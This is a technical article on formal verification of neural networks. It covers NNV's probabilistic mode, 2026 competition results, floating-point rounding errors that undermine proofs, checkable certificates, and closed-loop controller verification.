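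Let the required coverage be 1 − ε, and call an error "large" if it is among the largest fraction ε of errors under the sampling distribution. VeriVITAL's examples use the second-largest calibration error as the limit. If two or more calibration errors are large, this limit is large too, and the coverage is sufficient. The coverage can therefore be too low only if at most one calibration error is large.

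Each of the m errors is independently large with probability ε. The probability of none is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and the probability of exactly one is mε(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻¹. The confidence is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ − mε(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻¹

This is the same as the Beta-distribution formula in VeriVITAL's documentation, with the second-largest error as the limit.

Tumlin and colleagues used m = 9,230 samples for a coverage and confidence of 99.9 per cent. With ε = 0.001, the two failure cases have probabilities of about 0.0000976 and 0.0009018, for a total of 0.0009994. The confidence is therefore just above 99.9 per cent, as claimed. With 9,229 samples the total would be 0.0010003, so 9,230 is the smallest sufficient number.

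The required number of samples depends strongly on the coverage, but not on the size of the network or the number of inputs. VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup* gives defaults of 99 per cent for both levels, for which the same formula requires only 662 samples. But a coverage of 99 per cent allows up to one random input in 100 to produce an output outside the set. In the first section's example, the inputs that violate y_B ≤ 2.9 fill 1/800 of the square, so a set with this coverage could miss every violation.

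The result also depends on the chosen distribution. An attacker using gradient search may easily find an input that is extremely rare under uniform sampling. Randomised smoothing, another sampling method, can give guarantees for every input within a given distance, but only for a version of the network that adds random noise to its inputs. The probabilistic mode applies to the original network, but its guarantee covers most inputs rather than all of them.

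### The TinyYOLO test

Tumlin and colleagues tested the mode on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They randomly selected three of the benchmark's 72 specifications, each allowing changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. The mode returned "proved" for all three at the 99.9 per cent levels, taking 111 to 132 seconds each on a high-end GPU.

The test shows that the method can run on a network with 8,112 inputs and 21,125 outputs, but three properties are too few to estimate how often it would succeed. Each specification also requires its own calibration sample, although the program can draw one quickly because it only has to run the network.

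NNV's star methods cannot verify TinyYOLO, but other sound verifiers can. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties without relying on probabilities, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each. NNV solved none within the limit of five minutes per instance.

### Which competition verdicts are proofs?

A probabilistic verdict can look the same as a proof in NNV's output, because the inflated set is an ordinary star and NNV checks it against the specification with the same function. The competition also has no separate label for probabilistic results. The NNV team says it used the probabilistic mode in 2026 but does not name the benchmarks, so readers cannot tell from the published report how many of the 1,028 "proved" verdicts are proofs.

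The most doubtful results are the 93 on cifar100 and the 80 on tinyimagenet. Both benchmarks use image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and at least 3,072 inputs, and the time limit was 100 seconds per instance. Their designers removed the properties that simple bound propagation could prove. SuperSimple proved none of the remaining properties, even with optimised slopes. It would be surprising if star sets on a CPU had proved 93 on cifar100, five more than PyRAT, when approximate stars proved nothing on OVAL21 in up to 15 minutes per instance. The probabilistic mode uses a GPU and would fit the time limit much better.

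Two facts suggest otherwise. First, NNV received no penalties on either benchmark, although it failed to find 21 of the 33 known violations on cifar100 and 29 of the 39 on tinyimagenet. A method that overlooks rare inputs might have declared some of those instances safe. Second, n2v, which also has a probabilistic mode, proved nothing on either benchmark. Neither is decisive, because an inflated set can be large enough to give "unknown", and the two tools may have used different settings.

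The submission scripts would show whether the 173 verdicts are proofs. VeriVITAL's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* states that the submission code is available with the toolbox. Until someone has checked the scripts, it is safer not to count the verdicts as proofs. Without those verdicts, NNV would have had about 1,046 points and finished sixth, just behind CORA. The same question applies to the other "proved" verdicts on large networks, such as those on metaroom, though other tools proved nearly the same number there with sound methods.

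### Vibecheck

In its first year, Vibecheck finished second with 2,278.6 points, 97 per cent of α,β-CROWN's total. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who also work on nnenum, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent from Anthropic, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model.

The tool uses mixed-integer programming as well as star sets and branch and bound. It solved 3,108 instances in the regular track, compared with 1,378 for nnenum. The difference doesn't measure the value of the added methods alone, because nnenum ran without a GPU and entered only about half of the benchmarks. Wehbe and Bak do not report how often star sets, rather than the other methods, settled an instance.

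The competition revealed no errors in Vibecheck's verdicts, even though an AI agent wrote the tool quickly. Vibecheck solved all 100 sat_relu instances, whose answers the organisers know in advance. It also came first on SoundnessBench, whose designers hide counterexamples that gradient searches usually miss. It found 39 of these and did not declare an instance safe when it missed the counterexample. These results are good evidence that the code exercised by these benchmarks is sound, but they do not prove that the whole tool is.

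The result suggests that star sets remain useful in NNV as one method among several. The tools that combined bounds requiring little compute with selective splitting on a GPU did far better on large networks than the tools that relied mainly on stars.

### Transformers

NNV3 does not support the attention layers of transformers, and supporting them would require over-approximation because they are not piecewise linear. An attention layer scores each pair of image patches or words by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input. When the layer's input set is a star, each vector is affine in the predicate variables, so the product contains terms such as α₁α₂, which a star cannot represent exactly. The layer then applies softmax, which uses exponentials. The union-of-polytopes theorem therefore does not apply to networks with attention layers.

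Other tools can do this for small transformers. The competition's vit benchmark has two image classifiers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and three attention heads per layer. Each of its 200 specifications allows changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, with a limit of 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Proved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
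| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's perfect score on vit calls for caution because the benchmark's designers removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. A tool that declared every instance safe would have received the same score. ACT's lead on vit is also unexpected, since it proved only 35 properties on cifar100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. No tool found a counterexample on vit, so ACT's score could reflect either valid proofs or unsoundness.

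The 20 verdicts from n2v may be probabilistic, since its team lists a sampling mode among the tool's features and does not mention a star method for attention. NNV's probabilistic mode could in principle handle a transformer too, because it only needs to run the network, but NNV solved no instances on this benchmark.

These networks are tiny compared with language models, and their designers simplified them further by replacing the usual normalisation layers with a type that is easier to verify. In *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), NeuralSAT's developers work towards a set representation for verifying large GPT models.

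## What a proof of safety does and does not establish

An engineer who relies on a "proved" verdict assumes that the computer's arithmetic matches the mathematics, that the verifier has no bugs, that the input set X and the unsafe set U express the right requirement, and that the rest of the system behaves as expected.

### Rounding errors

The theorems about exact reachable sets assume real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so almost every operation involves rounding. On a computer that keeps three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep about seven digits in single precision and 16 in double precision, so their errors are much smaller. But running a network can take millions of operations, and different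 programs perform them in different orders. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on a CPU and a GPU, and neither output is guaranteed to match that of the function the verifier analysed.

The verifier also makes rounding errors. The star method uses LPs to determine whether a neuron is stable and whether an output star touches U. If the true maximum of a neuron's input is 10⁻⁹ but the LP solver returns −10⁻⁹, the program treats the neuron as inactive and never creates the star on which the neuron is active. The missing outputs lie very close to outputs the program did compute, so the error matters only when the safety margin is also tiny.

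Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to search systematically for inputs that a network misclassifies despite a proof of robustness. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes robustness as a mixed-integer program and solves it in double precision. They trained one small convolutional network on handwritten digits and another on colour photographs. For 32 images from each dataset, they adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust. They then searched the region covered by the proof for an input that the network would misclassify when actually run on a computer.

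They repeated the search for five ways of running the network in PyTorch, 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, they found a misclassified input that MIPVerify had ruled out. Each implementation failed at least eight times. Winograd convolution, a fast GPU method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the failures.

Jia and Rinard chose images with almost no margin, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary proofs fail. In every successful case, the correct label led by at most 0.00032 when the random search began. In the two-label classifier from the first section, with ε = 1, A leads B by at least 1, while single-precision rounding changes the scores by less than a millionth.

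A comfortable margin is therefore a good practical defence for a network that an engineer trained in good faith. Jia and Rinard do not accept it as a guarantee, because no fixed margin is large enough for every network. An attacker can supply a network whose last layers magnify rounding errors until they look like normal scores.

Over-approximation often provides some margin by accident. CROWN, the bound-propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the brightness-adjusted ones. This margin disappears when every neuron is stable, because the relaxation is then exact. Jia and Rinard built a network of this kind, and CROWN wrongly verified it as robust. NNV's approximate stars also add error only at unstable neurons, so they provide no margin on such a network either.

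### Rounding in the safe direction

A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three significant digits, this gives 1,000 + 4 + 4 a lower bound of 1,000 and an upper bound of 1,020, an interval that contains the true sum and the results of both orders of addition. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers describe their tool as floating-point sound on a CPU. They do not make the same claim for the GPU, which PyRAT uses for large networks.

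LP solvers need an additional step. Suppose the program needs an upper bound on vα, where Pα ≤ q and each α_j also lies in a known interval. For any row of multipliers λ with no negative entries,

vα ≤ λq + max (v − λP)α

where the maximum ignores Pα ≤ q and uses only the intervals. The inequality holds because λ(q − Pα) is never negative. An LP solver produces good multipliers as a by-product. If they are slightly wrong, the bound becomes looser but stays valid, provided the program rounds upwards when it evaluates the right-hand side.

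In the two-neuron example, both neurons are active where −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 and −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, with both variables between −1 and 1. The multipliers (0.5, 0.5) prove the exact bound α₁ ≥ 0. If the solver returned (0.4999, 0.5) instead, the formula would give α₁ ≥ −0.0002.

Jia and Rinard consider this kind of conservative solver more practical than exact arithmetic with fractions, because exact solvers are slow and every step that prepares the problem would also have to be exact. The result would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they found no deep learning library that supports such arithmetic.

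Even with conservative rounding, the analysis has to match the deployed implementation. If it assumes ordinary convolution, switching to Winograd convolution or to a lower-precision chip can invalidate the proof. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers to state which implementations their verdicts cover.

Another solution is to design the network so that rounding errors cannot accumulate. Suppose all activations and weights are multiples of fixed steps, so that every exact result is a multiple of 0.01. If the hardware's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact value. The verifier and the device then compute the same function. But engineers have to train the network under this restriction, and NNV3 cannot yet model fixed-point arithmetic, as Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge.

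### Bugs in the verifier

Even a correct algorithm can have faulty code. Earlier studies caught both Reluplex and MIPVerify giving occasional wrong answers, as Jia and Rinard note.

A "violated" verdict comes with a counterexample that anyone can check. The 2026 competition checked inputs exactly but allowed outputs a tolerance of 0.0001, so a false counterexample close to the boundary can pass the check. For ε = 1.49999, the two-label classifier is robust, but at one corner of the input square A leads B by only 0.00002. A tool would keep its points whether it returned "proved" or reported this corner as a counterexample.

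Ladner and colleagues accept this because their own reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic. The rule makes the check repeatable, but the result can still depend on the implementation, because different software or hardware could give a different answer for inputs so close to the boundary.

A "proved" verdict comes with no such evidence. The organisers can usually expose a false one only if another tool finds a counterexample, and on difficult problems every tool may miss one that exists. SoundnessBench addresses this by building hidden counterexamples into some of its 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and NeuralSAT 13. NeuralSAT also received eight penalties, all on instances for which another tool found a valid counterexample. NNV returned no verdicts on this benchmark.

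Ladner and colleagues count incorrect verdicts together with reported violations that lack a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safenlp (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safenlp (54), malware classifiers (2), ACAS Xu (1), cersyve (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | sat_relu |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution-shift benchmark (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image-generation benchmark |
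| CORA | 1 | sat_relu |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate, with its counterexample bug, had 955. NNV, n2v, PyRAT, Bright and Vibecheck had none.

The counts combine two kinds of failure. The more serious is a false "proved", where a tool reports that an unsafe network is safe. The other is an invalid counterexample, which is either a false alarm or poor evidence of a real violation. Most of the penalties for NeuralSAT and nnenum could be for invalid counterexamples. Both tools use LP solvers, whose solutions usually lie on the boundary of the allowed set, where rounding can push an input just outside. The 2026 rules no longer allow this, but the published results do not show whether it caused the penalties.

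A low penalty count is also weak evidence that a tool produces proofs. SobolBox, which only samples and optimises, received credit for 204 true properties and just two penalties. Both penalties were on the image-generation benchmark, where it found ten of the 12 known violations and probably declared the other two instances safe. It also received credit there for nine true properties, although no other tool proved more than eight.

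NNV's clean record is better evidence, because its main methods are sound in theory and many instances could have exposed an error. α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations in the regular track and NNV found 963, so NNV missed at least 219, but it reported none of those instances as safe. However, 81 of α,β-CROWN's violations were on two benchmarks where NNV returned no verdicts. Some of NNV's "proved" verdicts may also be probabilistic, so its record may not reflect its star methods alone.

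Users can test a verifier by running the network on sampled inputs and comparing each neuron's value with its computed range. A value that falls outside its range by more than rounding error reveals a bug. ACT includes such a check but still received ten penalties. These tests can miss an error that affects only a small part of the input set.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier could also write out its reasoning for a separate, much simpler program to check. In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over the square [−1, 1]². A proof that y never exceeds 2.5 needs four entries:

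| Active neurons | y | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | x₁ ≤ 1, twice | y ≤ 2 |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Second only | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Neither | 0 | None | y = 0 |

The checker confirms that the four cases cover every combination of modes and that the inequalities add up as stated. It does not solve any LPs, and it can use exact fractions. If the checker is correct, it will reject any false proof that a bug in the verifier produces.

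The main drawback is the size of the proof. For property 3 on ACAS Xu network 1-1, a proof based on the exact star set would need an entry for each of its 70,631 stars. Proofs that use over-approximation can be shorter because one entry can cover many stars.

Several groups are working on proof generation, and Ladner and colleagues name requiring proofs for "proved" verdicts as a long-term goal for the competition. A checked proof would remove most of the uncertainty about the verifier, but it would still describe the network in real arithmetic unless it also modelled the arithmetic used in deployment.

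### What the specification leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs in X, and it excludes only the outputs in U. Property 3 for ACAS Xu concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, so a proof of it does not apply to an intruder at 1,400 feet. The property also requires only that the system order some turn, so a network that always chose "strong left" would satisfy it, even when turning left was wrong.

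Similarly, a robustness proof shows that the label stays the same for images close to a tested one, but that label may be wrong. For the object-detection network TinyYOLO, a property holds if at least one bounding box still identifies the object, even if the network also draws boxes around objects that are not there.

Some specifications describe the real requirement only indirectly. The safenlp networks classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. According to Ladner and colleagues, safenlp's designers built the input sets by rewording each sentence in several ways, using a language model to turn every version into a vector, and taking the smallest box that contains these vectors. A proof covers the whole box, including vectors that may not correspond to any sentence. Another rewording of the same sentence may produce a vector outside the box,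 which the proof does not cover.

A mistake in the specification can also make a proof meaningless. If a file contains contradictory input limits, the input set X is empty, so the reachable set is also empty and every property holds. Running the network on one input that satisfies all the limits rules this out.

Verification cannot show that a specification is the right one, but it does make the requirement precise enough for others to examine. The requirement behind a test score or a general claim that a network is safe is harder to examine.

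### The cruise-control study

Even a good specification of a network leaves out the system that the network controls. Tran and colleagues showed why this system matters in their 2020 cruise-control study. Their controller is a ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons, which sets the car's acceleration ten times per second. The car must stay behind the car ahead by at least 10 metres plus 1.4 metres for every metre per second of its own speed. At 30 metres per second, this is 52 metres.

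In the test, the cars start 59 to 62 metres apart, with the rear car travelling at 30 to 30.5 metres per second. The lead car then brakes hard. NNV checked whether the rear car kept the required distance over the next five seconds, for six ranges of the lead car's initial speed and two models of the vehicles:

| Lead car's initial speed (m/s) | Linear model | Model with friction |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 30 | Proved | Violated |
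| 28 to 29 | Proved | Violated |
| 27 to 28 | Proved | Violated |
| 26 to 27 | Violated | Violated |
| 25 to 26 | Violated | Violated |
| 24 to 25 | Violated | Violated |

Tran and colleagues trained the controller with the linear model, and with that model it is safe when the lead car starts at 27 metres per second or more. After they added a small friction term, the controller was unsafe in all six cases. They conclude that training in simulation may not carry over to a real vehicle, because a model never matches reality exactly.

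The effect is surprisingly large, because at 30 metres per second the friction term slows a car by only about 0.05 metres per second squared. If the controller's commands stayed the same, this would change a car's position by less than 0.6 metres over five seconds. Friction also slows the faster car more, which should help the car behind keep its distance while it is the faster one. The safe cases may have had very little margin, or the controller may react strongly to small changes. The linear model also moves in steps of a tenth of a second, while the other model is continuous, so the study doesn't show that friction alone caused the violations.

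The comparison shows why open-loop proofs are not enough. The network is the same in both columns, so its open-loop properties are too. Proofs about the network alone therefore cannot explain why it is safe with one vehicle model and unsafe with the other.

### From single decisions to behaviour over time

A sequence of acceptable decisions can still lead to an accident. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory determines which network produces the next one. Suppose the network used after "strong left" advises "strong right", and the network used after "strong right" advises "strong left". Both could satisfy property 3, because each advises a turn. Together they could make the aircraft alternate between left and right turns while it continued roughly straight towards the intruder.

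The property also applies only briefly. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 600 feet per second cross the range from 1,800 to 1,500 feet in half a second. What happens next depends on how quickly the aircraft turns, how the intruder moves and which advisories follow, so a proof of collision avoidance has to account for all three.

Closed-loop verification does this by repeating an open-loop calculation. Xiang and colleagues set out the method in 2018 for systems whose next state depends linearly on the current state x and the control input u, with several possible linear rules. Starting from a set of possible states, the program:

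1. computes the set of control inputs that the network can produce from these states;
2. uses the system's equations to find the possible next states;
3. checks whether any of them is unsafe, then repeats the process from the new set.

The first step is open-loop reachability analysis. A solver that only decides whether one output property holds does not provide the set that the second step needs.

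The program also has to track which control input belongs to which state. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller computes u = −x, and the next state is x + u, which is always zero. If the program stores only the separate ranges of x and u, it has to allow every combination, so it computes a range of −2 to 2 for the next state. The range doubles at each step and reaches ±1,024 after ten steps.

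Star sets avoid this because they can describe x and u with the same predicate variable. If x = α and u = −α, then x + u is exactly zero. Tran and colleagues say this is why stars produce much less over-approximation than polyhedra in closed-loop analysis.

Exact closed-loop analysis still takes a lot of computation because the network can split every star again at each time step. For the cruise controller, NNV therefore enclosed all the stars in a single box after each step. The analysis took 10 to 19 seconds per case with the linear model and about five to six minutes with friction. Each proof covers only the five seconds of driving analysed.

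Checking a single time step can sometimes prove a property for all future time. Suppose a set S contains no unsafe states, and every state in S leads to a state in S at the next step. A system that starts in S then stays there and remains safe. If engineers combine the controller and the system's equations into one network, an open-loop verifier can check this condition. The cersyve benchmark uses this approach for several control tasks, and lsnc_relu uses a related condition to show that a drone settles at its target.

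These proofs still depend on the model of the system. A proof for lsnc_relu applies to the real drone only if the network approximates the drone's motion closely enough. The proofs must also cover wide input sets, and NNV proved almost none of the true properties in these two benchmarks in 2026.
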